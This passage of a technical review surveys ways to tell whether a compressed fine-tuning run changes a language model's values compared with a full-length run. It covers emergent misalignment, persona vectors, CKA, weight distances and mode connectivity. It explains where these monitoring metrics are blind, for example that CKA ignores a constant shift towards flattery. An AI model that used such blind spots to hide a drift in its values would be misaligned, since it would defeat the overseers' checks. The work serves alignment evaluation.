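*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) measures activation shifts along the evil vector in Qwen2.5-14B models fine-tuned on health data. Training data that moved activations further along the vector led to stronger evil expression. Data written in an evil character produced larger shifts and more evil behaviour than data that merely gave incorrect advice. These changes were large and deliberate, so the result is better evidence for ranking runs by their shifts than for interpreting small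 differences between them.

Nadaf showed that directions taken from the starting model can affect behaviour. Fine-tuning Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on bad advice made 27.7% of its answers misaligned. When Nadaf removed a small set of persona directions from the activations throughout training, the rate was zero, whereas removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Adding the persona directions to the original model, with no fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned.

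Removing the directions also stopped the model from learning to give the bad advice, so the intervention did not isolate broad misalignment. When Nadaf removed them after training, misalignment fell by only 36%. The rest may depend on other directions, so two endpoints could match on the persona directions and still differ in misalignment.

A harder test gave mixed results. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) reworded questions or added random tokens to them, then checked whether a misalignment direction predicted the resulting changes in how evil the models' answers were. Across six set-ups, the rank correlation between projection onto the direction and evilness ran from −0.06 to 0.69. The test compared prompts within one model rather than endpoints, but it shows that a direction can separate evil answers from harmless ones and still predict smaller variations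 poorly.

Li and colleagues also found that fine-tuned models were most evil on prompts that resembled the training data. This similarity could be measured before training from the original model's activations, and the average correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and later evilness was −0.73. Neutral prompts far from a company's conversations might therefore understate drift. Held-out user messages would be better test questions, perhaps alongside a neutral set.

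### One set of directions for both runs

Using directions from the starting model assumes that they still represent the same traits after months of training. Moskvoretskii and colleagues provide the best evidence for this. They extracted vectors for evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour at 17 points in the pretraining of OLMo-3-7B. They then steered a model with each vector, by adding a multiple of it to the model's activations while it wrote, and checked whether the trait became stronger.

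Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, and vectors from early checkpoints still steered the finished chat model. A direction that keeps its effect through nearly all of pretraining and several rounds of post-training will probably also keep it through six months of weekly updates. That supports using one fixed set of directions for the full-length and compressed runs.

Two results limit this support. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with their final versions. (Cosine similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.) In a second model, Apertus-8B, evil vectors from much of pretraining had almost no effect on the chat version.

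*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) also finds, in three model families, that the direction that best detects a concept is not the one that best steers it. A vector that still steers an endpoint could therefore have become less accurate for measuring the trait there. A laboratory can check by rebuilding the directions from each endpoint. If the new directions have a cosine near 1 with the old ones, the fixed set is probably safe to use. If the directions have rotated only in the compressed run, that difference is itself worth investigating.

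### Readable traces of the training data

Activation differences can also reveal what a model was trained on, without any trait chosen in advance. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) examines 33 models fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing a false fact or giving risky financial advice. The researchers ran 10,000 samples of ordinary web text through each fine-tuned model and the original model, then averaged the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens.

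The team interpreted the activation differences by translating them into related words and by steering with them. One model had acquired a preference for cats from training only on number sequences. Its activation difference translated into words such as "cat" and "kitty", and steering with it produced mentions of cats in answers about other subjects. An AI agent given such results and allowed to send five prompts to the models identified the broad purpose of the fine-tuning for 91% of them. An agent with 50 prompts but none of these results did so for 39%.

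These traces would probably fade on a varied stream of training data. Minder and colleagues think they arise because every training example shares a theme, so the model can lower its loss by always favouring that theme. Adding one part web text to ten parts false-fact training data sharply reduced the traces. With equal parts, the agent's average grade never rose above 2 out of 5. Broad chat tuning left little or no trace. The mixing also weakened one small model's belief in the false facts, so part of the fading there may reflect weaker learning.

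A company's weekly conversations are closer to chat tuning than to a thousand variations on one false fact, so the method is unlikely to detect small differences between two runs on such a stream. It could still detect an effect of data order. Suppose the final week consists mostly of questions about a new product. The full-length run trains on that week by itself, while a compressed run that shuffles all 26 weeks mixes it with unrelated data, and mixing of this kind made the traces fade. The full-length endpoint might then show a trace of the product that the compressed one lacks. That trace would reflect a difference in recent training data, and the laboratory would still have to test whether the models' values differ.

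### The shared drift axis

Fine-tuning moves activations in much the same way whatever it teaches, which is the main objection to reading a projection as a value. In *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution*, Hunter, Terry and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 24 copies of Qwen3-8B-Base, each towards a different trait, and averaged each copy's change in activations over 50 neutral prompts. These fine-tuning directions record how training changed the model, whereas trait directions come from contrasting prompts.

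A single shared axis accounted for 52% of each fine-tuning direction's length. All 276 pairs of directions had a positive cosine, between 0.09 and 0.84. The shared axis explains much of this, because two directions that each have 52% of their length along it and are otherwise unrelated have a cosine of 0.52², or 0.27.

Hunter and colleagues found no evidence that training for opposite traits, such as caring about humans and acquiring resources, moves activations in opposite directions. Even after they removed the shared axis, such pairs were no more opposed than random pairs (p = 0.68). This result does not rule out a weak opposition, and each trait had only one training run.

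In *PERSONA* (2026), vectors built from prompts for opposing personality traits have strongly negative cosines, so prompting a model to be kind or cruel moves its activations in opposite directions. Training a model towards opposite traits apparently need not have this effect. Projecting a fine-tuned endpoint onto a prompt-based direction assumes that training for a trait moves activations in the same direction as prompting for it, which Hunter and colleagues' result puts in doubt.

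In the invented example, suppose that fine-tuning on any data, even neutral text, moves the model along the first activation. The full-length run shifted the activations by (1, 1, 2) and the compressed run by (3, −0.5, −1), and the two runs seemed to match because both had a sycophancy shift of 1.4. Setting the first number to zero removes the drift, which leaves a sycophancy shift of 0.8 for the full-length run and −0.4 for the compressed run. The compressed run's apparent sycophancy therefore came entirely from drift.

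Nghiem and colleagues found a similar pattern in real models, although they used prompt-based directions. In Llama and Gemma, fine-tuning on harmless school mathematics and on harmful medical advice moved the seven trait scores in nearly the same direction, with a cosine of about 0.98 to a common axis. The main difference was that the harmful data moved the scores further. They also trained models on the same sports questions with either dangerous or harmless answers. Llama's trait scores moved 72% as far with the harmless answers as with the dangerous ones, yet harmless training produced almost no misaligned answers in any model.

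A larger projection may mean only that a run changed the model more. Compression is likely to have this effect because it often raises the learning rate. If the compressed endpoint scores higher on every trait, general drift is a likelier explanation than a simultaneous change in seven values. The scores overlap even without drift, because the seven directions are not at right angles to one another.

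Equal projections can also mislead, because two runs whose drift has levelled off may have equal scores even though one has trained far longer. In Nghiem and colleagues' LoRA runs, drift built up over roughly 60 steps, but with full fine-tuning it levelled off within 10 steps.

Evaluators can train control copies on neutral data under each schedule, estimate the drift axis from them, and remove it before projecting. But drift can include real changes in behaviour. Hunter and colleagues found that training Qwen3.5-9B towards many different traits tended to make it refuse fewer harmful requests and care less about the user. Training on data meant to teach no particular trait changed it in the same direction, but by less. The changes made the model more like its base version, which suggests that fine-tuning partly undoes earlier training in how to behave as an assistant.

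These behavioural results come from a newer model than the activation results, so the two kinds of drift may not be the same. If they are related, removing the drift axis would hide a real change in values, possibly the largest one on a company's varied conversations. A laboratory should therefore report the shift along the drift axis as a separate score, next to the trait projections with and without that axis.

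### Whether the same features recur

Comparing endpoints along fixed directions works best if misalignment uses the same internal features each time it develops, which it sometimes does across datasets. Nadaf compared models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice and found that their activations had shifted in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Haseeb and Tahir traced misalignment in three such models to individual attention heads, the components that move information between words, and found that three of the five most important heads were the same in all three models. Replacing the financial model's five heads with the original model's versions cut misaligned answers from 50.7% to 12.5%.

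The directions no longer agree when the datasets look different. Li and colleagues found a cosine of 0.77 between the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice in Olmo-3.1-32B, but −0.04 between those from medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the medical model raised its misalignment rate from 4.5% to 15.3%, while removing the medical-advice direction lowered it to 1.3%. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) likewise reports nearly unrelated directions for different datasets. A misalignment score based on one direction could therefore miss misalignment that comes from a different kind of data.

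A full-length run and its compressed version train on the same data, so variation between seeds matters more here. The evidence on seeds comes from one informal check. A researcher fine-tuned a Llama and a Qwen model with three seeds each and listed the 200 internal features that changed most in each run. In Llama, 145 features appeared on all three lists, including all ten that an earlier run had linked to misalignment. In Qwen, 158 features appeared on all three lists, including only five of the ten linked to misalignment, though nine of those ten appeared on at least two lists.

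Most of the features recur, though in Qwen the ones that matter most for values were less stable than the rest. The check also compared only which features changed, not by how much, and two seeds could change the same sycophancy feature by very different amounts.

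## Overall similarity of internal representations

Trait directions cover only a few of the thousands of dimensions in a model's activations. Similarity measures compare the whole representation, so they might reveal differences that nobody thought to test for. But the most popular one, centred kernel alignment (CKA), discards the kind of change that trait directions measure.

### Three ways to compare representations

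Both endpoints read the same n prompts, and the laboratory records each model's activations at one layer, often at the last token. This gives two tables, X and Y, with a row for each prompt and a column for each dimension. The laboratory then centres each table by subtracting its average row from every row. For centred tables, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The same number comes from listing, for each model, how similar its activations are for every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two lists, as *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains. It runs from 0 to 1.

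Rotating all of a model's activations, or multiplying them by one constant, does not change the CKA score. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which introduced CKA for comparing networks, argues that a measure should ignore these two changes but not every invertible linear transformation. Ignoring rotation helps because two networks that start from different random weights may hold the same information along different axes.

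Canonical correlation analysis finds weighted sums of X's columns that correlate as strongly as possible with weighted sums of Y's columns, then averages the correlations. It is more permissive because it ignores any invertible linear transformation, even one that stretches a single direction a thousandfold. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) argues that some of these transformations change what a network does. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) report in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of more than 50 measures, that any two tables of full rank count as equivalent when there are more dimensions than prompts. A model with 5,120 dimensions would therefore need well over 5,120 prompts.

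Orthogonal Procrustes rotates or reflects one table to fit the other as closely as possible and measures the remaining distance, min ‖XQ − Y‖ over all rotations and reflections Q. This distance is sensitive to scaling and to a constant shift, but researchers often centre and rescale the tables first, which removes both effects.

### A constant shift leaves CKA at exactly 1

Suppose the compressed endpoint's activations equal the full-length endpoint's plus the same vector b on every prompt, so that Y = X + 1bᵀ, where 1 is a column of n ones. Centring multiplies a table by H = I − 11ᵀ/n. Since H1 = 0,

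HY = HX + H1bᵀ = HX.

The two centred tables are identical, so CKA is 1 however large b is. But the trait score changes by b · d, where d is the trait direction.

An invented example has three prompts, two dimensions and a sycophancy direction d = (0.6, 0.8). The shift (3, 4) has length 5 and points along d. In the last two columns, the shift affects only one prompt.

| | Full-length | All prompts shifted | Only prompt 1 shifted | Only prompt 3 shifted |
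|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | (1, 1) | (4, 5) | (4, 5) | (1, 1) |
| Prompt 2 | (3, 1) | (6, 5) | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| Prompt 3 | (2, 4) | (5, 8) | (2, 4) | (5, 8) |
| Average | (2, 2) | (5, 6) | (3, 3.33) | (3, 3.33) |
| Average shift along d | | 5 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
| CKA with full-length | | 1 | 0.53 | 0.96 |

The largest change in sycophancy gets a perfect similarity score. The Procrustes distance for this change is 8.6 without centring, but centring reduces it to zero. Canonical correlation is 1 in all three cases because there are so few prompts.

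When the shift varies between prompts, each prompt i moves by an average b plus a remainder δᵢ. Centring removes b, so CKA responds only to the remainders. How much it responds also depends on where the prompts already lie. Prompt 3 is already far out in roughly the direction of the shift, so moving it further mostly stretches the existing pattern. Moving prompt 1 instead rearranges the pattern and lowers CKA much more for the same change in the average trait score.

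Unlike Kaplan's behavioural test, CKA cannot put an upper limit on the drift it might have missed, because adding the same vector to every representation leaves the score unchanged, however large the vector is.

### The choice of prompts

Suppose the compressed run makes an assistant more flattering only when users show it their own writing. If every test prompt contains a user's draft, all the activations shift by about the same amount and CKA stays near 1. If half the prompts contain drafts and half are factual questions, the two halves move relative to each other and the score can fall. When a fraction f of the prompts shifts by a vector s and the rest do not move, the squared size of the shift remaining after centring averages f(1 − f)‖s‖² per prompt. This is largest when half the prompts shift and zero when all of them do.

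Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty*, show how much the prompts matter in real models. They fine-tuned two sizes of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. Compliance with harmful requests rose from 10.0% to 20.3% in the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% in the 7B model, while accuracy on graduate-level science questions stayed within three points. (The same training did not have this effect on a 14B version or on two models from other families.) They then computed the CKA distance (1 − CKA) between each original model and its fine-tuned copy, once on harmful requests and once on everyday instructions.

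In one layer of the 3B model, the distance on harmful requests was 2.27 times the distance on everyday ones, so a laboratory that tested only everyday prompts would have missed more than half of the change in that layer. In the last layers of the 7B model, the ratio was only 0.70 to 0.91.

Zhu and colleagues also measured the shift along a refusal direction in the layers where the CKA ratio peaked. The shift averaged −7.08 (away from refusal) in the 7B model but only −0.013 in the 3B model, where shifts in different layers cancelled out. Yet the 3B model had the higher CKA ratio, and compliance rose by similar amounts in both models, so the two kinds of measurement are not interchangeable.

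Using too few prompts can also inflate standard CKA. When there are few prompts and many dimensions, unrelated activations are nearly at right angles to one another, so both models' lists of similarities look alike. For two tables of random noise with p dimensions and n prompts, standard CKA is about p/(p + n), or 0.95 with 4,096 dimensions and 200 prompts. Real activations concentrate in fewer directions, which reduces the inflation, but the laboratory should still use the debiased version of CKA that the survey recommends for such cases.

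### Older tests of the measures

Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, tested whether the measures respond to changes that affect what a network can do. They took activations from the last layer of BERT, an early language model, and deleted principal components (directions of variation), starting with the smallest. After each deletion, they trained a simple classifier to tell positive film reviews from negative ones using the remaining components. A deletion counted as detectable once the measured distance between the original and reduced activations exceeded the distance between two models with different random seeds.

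CKA did not reach that threshold until 97% of the components had been removed and the classifier's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%. Procrustes reached it at about 85%, with accuracy at 70%, and a weighted form of canonical correlation reached it at about 55%, with accuracy at 75%. Canonical correlation, however, was too sensitive to the random seed. It measured a greater distance between the seventh layers of two models trained from different seeds than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

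CKA is insensitive to directions with little spread because it weights each direction by the fourth power of its spread. A direction with a tenth of the spread of another counts for a ten-thousandth as much. If a table of activations has one direction with a spread of 10 and another with a spread of 1, doubling the smaller spread leaves the CKA between the original and changed tables above 0.999. A disposition that varies along a low-spread direction could therefore change a great deal while barely affecting the score.

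Ding and colleagues ran an experiment that closely resembles a comparison of two endpoints, using 100 copies of BERT that started from the same weights and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The copies performed similarly on familiar test data, but their accuracy on a set of trick questions ranged from 0 to nearly 60%. The team correlated each copy's distance from the most accurate copy with the gap in accuracy between them. The rank correlation was 0.46 for CKA, 0.55 for Procrustes and 0.57 for canonical correlation, even though the activations came from familiar data. So similarity measures can detect hidden differences in behaviour, at least when these are large. When the pretraining seeds varied as well, no measure's correlation exceeded 0.25 on either of two other tests.

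Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024), in *ReSi*, extended the comparison to 24 measures and six tests. CKA ranked first for language models, eighth for vision models and eleventh for models of graphs. Among ten BERT models trained to classify film reviews, however, it tracked differences in output probabilities on individual items (correlation 0.48) better than differences in accuracy (−0.06). It scored only 0.38 out of 1 at separating BERT models that relied on different clues in the text, though it perfectly separated image models that relied on different visual clues. CKA could therefore miss the difference between two endpoints that behave alike for different internal reasons.

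### Similarity and behaviour in recent models

In *Convergence Without Understanding*, Usama and Chang (2026) found that language models can have similar representations and still reason differently. They compared 14 models in pairs on 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and truthfulness, then added two larger models as a check. Average CKA was 0.897 on problems that most of the models failed and 0.830 on problems that most of them solved, although mathematics showed the reverse. Pairs that gave different answers had a higher CKA (0.951) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.906). CKA was also higher between models with random weights (0.864) than between trained models (0.612).

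Some of these gaps may come from differences in group size, since standard CKA is inflated when a group has fewer problems. But the difference between layers is too large for group size alone to explain. Average CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a simple classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly, and 0.274 in the layers after. Two fine-tuned versions of one model will be far more alike than models from different families, but the later layers are probably still the better place to look for a difference.

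*Representational Similarity and Model Behavior in Multi-Agent Interaction* (Potter, Eisape and colleagues, 2026) found that similarity predicted behaviour. The study had 276 pairs drawn from 23 models play four cooperation games and do four creative tasks. In one game, a model guessed a secret word from its partner's one-word hint, and correct guesses rose by about 66% from the least similar pair to the most similar. More similar pairs also produced less novel joint creative work. The relation held after the researchers controlled for model size and differences in ability. But these outcomes show how well two models work together, not whether they have the same values. The CKA scores also ran from 0.106 to 0.92, a much wider range than two endpoints of one model would cover.

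The highest score, 0.92, came from comparing a model with itself. It was below 1 because the team averaged CKA over every combination of layers, and different layers of one model are not identical. A score therefore means little unless the reader knows how it was calculated, and a comparison of the endpoints of two runs should match each layer with the same layer in the other model.

In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on mathematics and code and tested them at intermediate checkpoints. Some dispositions, including sycophancy, got worse early in supervised fine-tuning and then partly recovered, while the activations kept moving further from those of the starting model. The distance between activations can therefore grow without behavioural drift growing. Shifts in the directions for particular concepts, such as refusal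 and power-seeking, followed behavioural drift more closely, with correlations of up to 0.95.

### Interpreting a score between two endpoints

A high CKA between a full-length and a compressed endpoint shows only that, at this layer and on these prompts, the two models arrange the prompts in much the same way along the directions that vary most. The models could still differ by a constant shift towards flattery, by a change along a minor direction or in their behaviour on other prompts. A low score shows that the arrangements differ, but the cause could be writing style, subject knowledge or a part of the representation that hardly affects the output. Klabunde and colleagues note in their survey that models that behave differently must normally differ in their representations at some layer, but models with different representations may behave the same.

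No CKA score is inherently "high" or "low" either, so CKA, like churn, needs a baseline from two full-length endpoints with different seeds. If those two score 0.995 with each other and the compressed endpoint scores 0.98 with one of them, the compressed endpoint is four times as far from that endpoint as the other full-length one is, measured by 1 − CKA. Pairs of compressed endpoints also need to be compared with this baseline, because compression may make the results more variable.

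The two endpoints need to be compared directly with each other, because their distances from the starting model don't show how similar they are. Phang, Liu and Bowman (2021), in *Fine-Tuned Transformers Show Clusters of Similar Representations Across Layers*, fine-tuned an early language model twice from the same weights. The later layers of the two copies resembled each other but differed greatly from those of the original. Two endpoints can also be equally far from the starting model but in different directions.

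Endpoints of the same model allow a simpler measurement that avoids CKA's main defect. Their axes should still largely correspond, so there is little reason to ignore rotation. Ignoring it can even do harm, since a rotation that moved flattery onto the axis for refusal would leave CKA at 1 but change how later layers respond. The laboratory can subtract the two tables directly and split the average squared distance into two parts:

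(1/n) Σ‖yᵢ − xᵢ‖² = ‖b‖² + (1/n) Σ‖δᵢ‖²

The first part is the constant shift, which CKA discards, and the second is the variation between prompts. In the invented example, shifting all three prompts gives 25 + 0, and shifting only one gives 2.8 + 5.6. The laboratory should report both parts next to the same figures for pairs of full-length runs with different seeds, and use trait directions to test whether the constant shift is related to values.

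## Distance between weights

Behavioural tests and activation measures can miss a difference if the laboratory chose the wrong prompts. Comparing weights needs no prompts, and two models with identical weights behave identically on every input. But runs with different seeds never end with identical weights, and the distance between the weights is a poor guide to whether the models' values differ.

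### Length, direction and layers

Let θ₀ be the starting weights. The full-length run adds Δ_F = θ_F − θ₀ to them, and the compressed run adds Δ_C = θ_C − θ₀. The Euclidean distance between the endpoints is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching weights:

‖θ_C − θ_F‖ = ‖Δ_C − Δ_F‖

The cosine between the two changes compares their directions and ignores their lengths:

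cos(Δ_F, Δ_C) = (Δ_F · Δ_C) / (‖Δ_F‖ ‖Δ_C‖)

The distance between final weights can be the same whether a compressed run has learned something partly different from the full-length run or has overshot it. Suppose the full-length run moves the weights by 3 units. A compressed run that moves them by 3 units at an angle of 60° to that change (a cosine of 0.5) ends 3 units from the full-length run's final weights. So does a compressed run that moves them by 6 units in the same direction as the full-length run.

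A laboratory can also apply both formulas to each layer separately. *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models* (2026) divides the size of the change by the size of the original weights, which makes layers of different sizes comparable. In its experiments, training on school mathematics moved the weights most, while training on science questions and code changed them more locally. Such local changes may have little effect on the total distance. If 32 layers each differ by 1 unit, the total distance is √32, or 5.66. Doubling the difference in one layer raises the total by only 5%, to 5.92.

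### Comparing LoRA endpoints

LoRA endpoints should be compared by the product BA, including its scaling factor, because many pairs of matrices give the same product. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) warns that even the apparent importance of one rank component can depend on an arbitrary choice among these pairs. For example, suppose one endpoint has the matrices B and A and the other has −B and −A. Corresponding matrices have a cosine similarity of −1, but the products are equal, so the models are identical. Averaging the products would leave the model unchanged, but averaging B with −B and A with −A would give zero and undo the training.

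*W2T* (2026) removes the ambiguity with a singular value decomposition, which splits the product into separate directions ordered by strength and gives the same result for every equivalent pair. For the cosine alone there is a shortcut:

(B_F A_F) · (B_C A_C) = trace[(B_Fᵀ B_C)(A_C A_Fᵀ)]

Both brackets hold r by r matrices, so at rank 16 the laboratory never has to build the 4,096 by 4,096 products. But if a run merges its adapter into the weights every week, the last adapter contains only the last week's change, so the laboratory has to subtract the original weights from the fully merged ones to get the total change.

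Even the products can differ greatly just because the runs used different random seeds. LoRA training normally starts with B at zero and A at random. If G is the gradient for the full weight matrix and η is the learning rate, one step of plain gradient descent makes the product −ηG AᵀA, which keeps only the part of G that falls within r random directions, where r is the LoRA rank. Different seeds give different directions, so after one step on the same data the two products have an expected cosine of about r/d, where d is the width of A. With a rank of 16 and a width of 4,096, that is 0.004. Further training can bring the products closer together, but a low cosine between two LoRA endpoints is evidence of different values only if two full-length runs with different seeds have a clearly higher one.

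### How total distance hides a small drift

As a hypothetical example, suppose each run's weight change contains independent random noise of norm 3. In a space with millions of dimensions, the two noise vectors are almost exactly at right angles, so the endpoints lie √(3² + 3²) = 4.24 apart. Suppose the compressed run also acquires a trait, such as extra sycophancy, that adds a component of norm 0.5 at right angles to the noise. The distance becomes √(3² + 3² + 0.5²) = 4.27, an increase of less than 1%.

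A small change in the noise would have a larger effect. If one run's noise had norm 3.06 instead of 3, the distance would rise to 4.29 with no change in the trait. The trait component would have to be about 1.9, almost four times its size here, to increase the distance by 10%.

The same difference is hard to detect in the total distance between the endpoints but easy to see along the right direction. If the noise were spread evenly over a million weights, it would typically separate the endpoints by only about 0.004 along any one direction chosen in advance. The trait component of 0.5 would be more than a hundred times larger. Real training noise is not spread evenly, however, and the laboratory has to know which direction to measure.

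### Movement without a change in behaviour

A larger learning rate can increase the distance without changing behaviour. In the simplified account of Adam, the random part of the movement has variance kη² after k steps, so doubling the learning rate over the same number of steps doubles the typical size of that movement. Where the loss is nearly flat, the extra movement hardly affects the model's answers. *DeLoRA* (2025) confirms that LoRA moved an image generator's weights further from their original values at higher learning rates. However, performance had fallen by the time the rate reached four times its base value, so the result does not confirm that the extra movement leaves behaviour unchanged.

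Reinforcement learning experiments show more clearly that weights can move without much effect. In *Not How Many, But Which*, Sehanobish and Lovering (2026) kept A fixed and trained only a small subset of the entries in B, chosen either at random or by how consistently the gradient pushed them in one direction. On mathematics problems, training random subsets moved the weights about as far as the other methods did but barely changed the models' predictions of likely next words. The accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model rose from 17.4% to 18.8% with 10,000 random entries, and to 43.6% with 10,000 entries chosen by gradient consistency. The choice mattered much less in supervised fine-tuning on everyday instructions, because successive gradients mostly agreed and nearly any subset could learn. Distance may therefore be less misleading for supervised runs.

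The size of the weight change is also a weak predictor of forgetting. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a small image network on a new task in many ways and measured how much of an old task it forgot. Three measures of weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original and fine-tuned outputs on the new task accounted for 96%. In their language models, the divergence accounted for 71%. Forgetting is a loss of skill, though, and a change in values may not follow the same pattern.

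Shenfeld and colleagues also noticed that when a model stores its weights in bfloat16, very small updates can disappear in rounding. Just above 1, neighbouring bfloat16 values are 0.0078 apart, so adding 0.001 to a weight of 1 a hundred times leaves it unchanged, while a single update of 0.1 changes it. A full-length run with many small updates could therefore lose changes that a compressed run keeps. Storing the trained weights in 32-bit precision during both runs largely avoids this.

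### Evidence that direction matters more than length

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) ran the most detailed test in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models*. They found that most of what LoRA changes in a model's activations is the same for every input, and CKA discards this kind of change. They therefore trained a much simpler adapter, one constant vector per layer, to give 18 models traits such as answering in French or talking like a pirate. After training, they stretched, shrank and rotated the vectors and measured how strongly each trait remained.

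Within a run, the component along the trained direction accounted for a median of 62% of the variation in trait strength, compared with 24% for distance from the trained vector and 13% for length. Halving the vector moved it by only half its length but cut the average trait score from 0.434 to 0.077. Adding a random sideways component twice as long as the vector changed the score by at most 16% of its peak, provided the component along the trained direction stayed within its effective range. Sideways movement did more damage when it pointed towards another trait. These vectors have far fewer dimensions than a LoRA update, and the traits are mostly matters of style, so the percentages may not apply to something like deception.

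Schreiber and Goldstein describe two earlier studies that looked for misalignment in the weights. Fierro and Roger (2025) showed that the cosine between a fine-tuning update and a misalignment direction in weight space can detect emergent misalignment during training, without behavioural tests. Arturi and colleagues (2025) showed that harmful fine-tuning tasks converge on a shared parameter subspace, a limited set of directions in the weights. Both studies used models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, a size at which Schreiber and Goldstein saw no consistent misalignment after fine-tuning on insecure code.

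For a comparison of endpoints, a laboratory could take m, the weights of an insecure-code copy minus those of a secure-code copy, and compute

(Δ_C − Δ_F) · m / ‖m‖.

A positive value means the compressed run moved further towards the insecure-code copy. As with trait directions in activations, the laboratory would have to check that m does not simply reflect writing style or the total amount of training.

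A small cosine with m can still be far above chance. Two random directions in a space of N weights typically have a cosine of about 1/√N, which is 0.0001 for a hundred million weights, so a cosine of 0.01 would be a hundred times that. But such a value would mean little if harmless training also produced it, so the laboratory should first test m on runs known to be harmful and runs known to be harmless.

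Ahmed, Makedonski and Grabowski (2026), in *TensorMutation*, measured how closely direction in weight space tracks behaviour. They trained a network to predict how a training fault, such as a poor learning rate, batch size or number of passes over the data, would change a classifier's weights. They then applied each predicted change and compared the result with a classifier actually trained with that fault. The behavioural score was the overlap between the inputs that each of these two classifiers got wrong but the original got right.

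For a given classifier, weight changes with a better cosine tended to reproduce the behaviour better, with median rank correlations of 0.34 and 0.24 for two versions of the method. Across classifiers, the correlations were about −0.1. The within-classifier correlations are more relevant here because the compressed and full-length runs start from the same model, but they are weak. Training the predictor to match the direction of the weight change improved the cosine for all nine test classifiers but the behavioural score for only five. Random changes of the same length did better than the predicted ones on four of the nine.

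Ahmed and colleagues studied small classifiers rather than language models, and they compared predicted weight changes with real ones rather than comparing two trained endpoints. They present the correlations as descriptive. With only nine classifiers, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with anything from roughly −0.7 to 0.6.

Other methods interpret a weight difference without choosing a trait first. *Watch the Weights* (2025) argues that the strongest singular directions of the difference encode the main behaviours added by fine-tuning, and checks how closely a prompt's activations align with them. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) trains an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model describe its own changes, which can reveal deliberately hidden behaviours. Either method could suggest what to test when two endpoints differ. But a slight drift may not be among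 the strongest directions, and nobody appears to have tried these methods on two runs over the same data.

### The straight line between two endpoints

Linear mode connectivity tests the region between two endpoints. The laboratory mixes their weights in different proportions, θ_a = aθ_F + (1 − a)θ_C with a between 0 and 1, and measures the loss L of each mixture. The barrier height is the largest value of

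L(θ_a) − [aL(θ_F) + (1 − a)L(θ_C)].

If the barrier is near zero, the endpoints are linearly connected and probably lie in the same basin, a region of low loss. A high barrier means some mixture of their weights is much worse than the endpoints.

*Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (Juneja, Bansal et al., 2022) linked these barriers to behaviour. It compared 100 copies of BERT, fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another, that differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The copies formed two clusters, with low barriers within each and higher ones between them. The clusters had almost equal average accuracy on ordinary questions, at 84.4% and 83.9%. On trick questions, average accuracy was 30.1% in the larger cluster and 9.6% in the smaller. Models in the smaller cluster tended to accept any conclusion that reused the same words, such as "The dog was scared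 by the cat" from "The dog scared the cat".

Barriers computed from ordinary data thus revealed a difference that accuracy on ordinary data did not. But Euclidean distance separated the models about as well, so distance can be enough when the difference is large. The clusters also did not appear in RoBERTa, a similar model with longer pretraining. When Juneja and colleagues connected models from the two clusters by a curved path of nearly constant ordinary loss, the loss on trick questions rose along the path. Low ordinary loss between two models therefore does not guarantee that they generalise alike.

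Models can also behave alike despite large barriers between them. In *Transformers Learn the Mestre-Nagao Heuristic* (2026), 50 small transformers trained on a number-theory problem agreed on 99.2% of test answers even though large barriers separated them. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that models usually connect in a straight line if they share the early part of their training. Two fine-tuned endpoints of one language model share all of its pretraining, so a low barrier is expected whether or not their values match, and a high barrier would be more surprising. The forum post *Speculative inferences about path dependence in LLM supervised fine-tuning* argues that a very large learning rate can push a run into a different basin. If so, the test would be a useful check on a compressed run that uses such a learning rate.

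Gröger and colleagues scored behaviour along the line instead of loss, which is closer to what a study of values needs. They joined 369 pairs of vectors, each pair trained for the same trait with different seeds. At the weakest point on the line, the median pair kept 100% of the trait's strength, and pairs stayed connected even in a model where their cosine similarity was only 0.13. So two runs can reach the same behaviour with vectors that point in quite different directions.

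The laboratory should score each disposition at several points on the line between the full-length and compressed endpoints, mixing the LoRA products rather than the separate matrices. If sycophancy rises steadily from 10% at one end to 16% at the other while the loss stays flat, the endpoints are linearly connected but still differ by 6 percentage points in sycophancy.

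## A side-by-side comparison of the metrics

Most experiments test only one kind of metric, which makes it hard to tell whether trait directions work better than weight distances or plain training loss. Nghiem and colleagues compared several metrics with their own monitor for emergent misalignment on the same fine-tuning runs, judging each by how well it predicted the result of a behavioural test.

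### The monitor and its test

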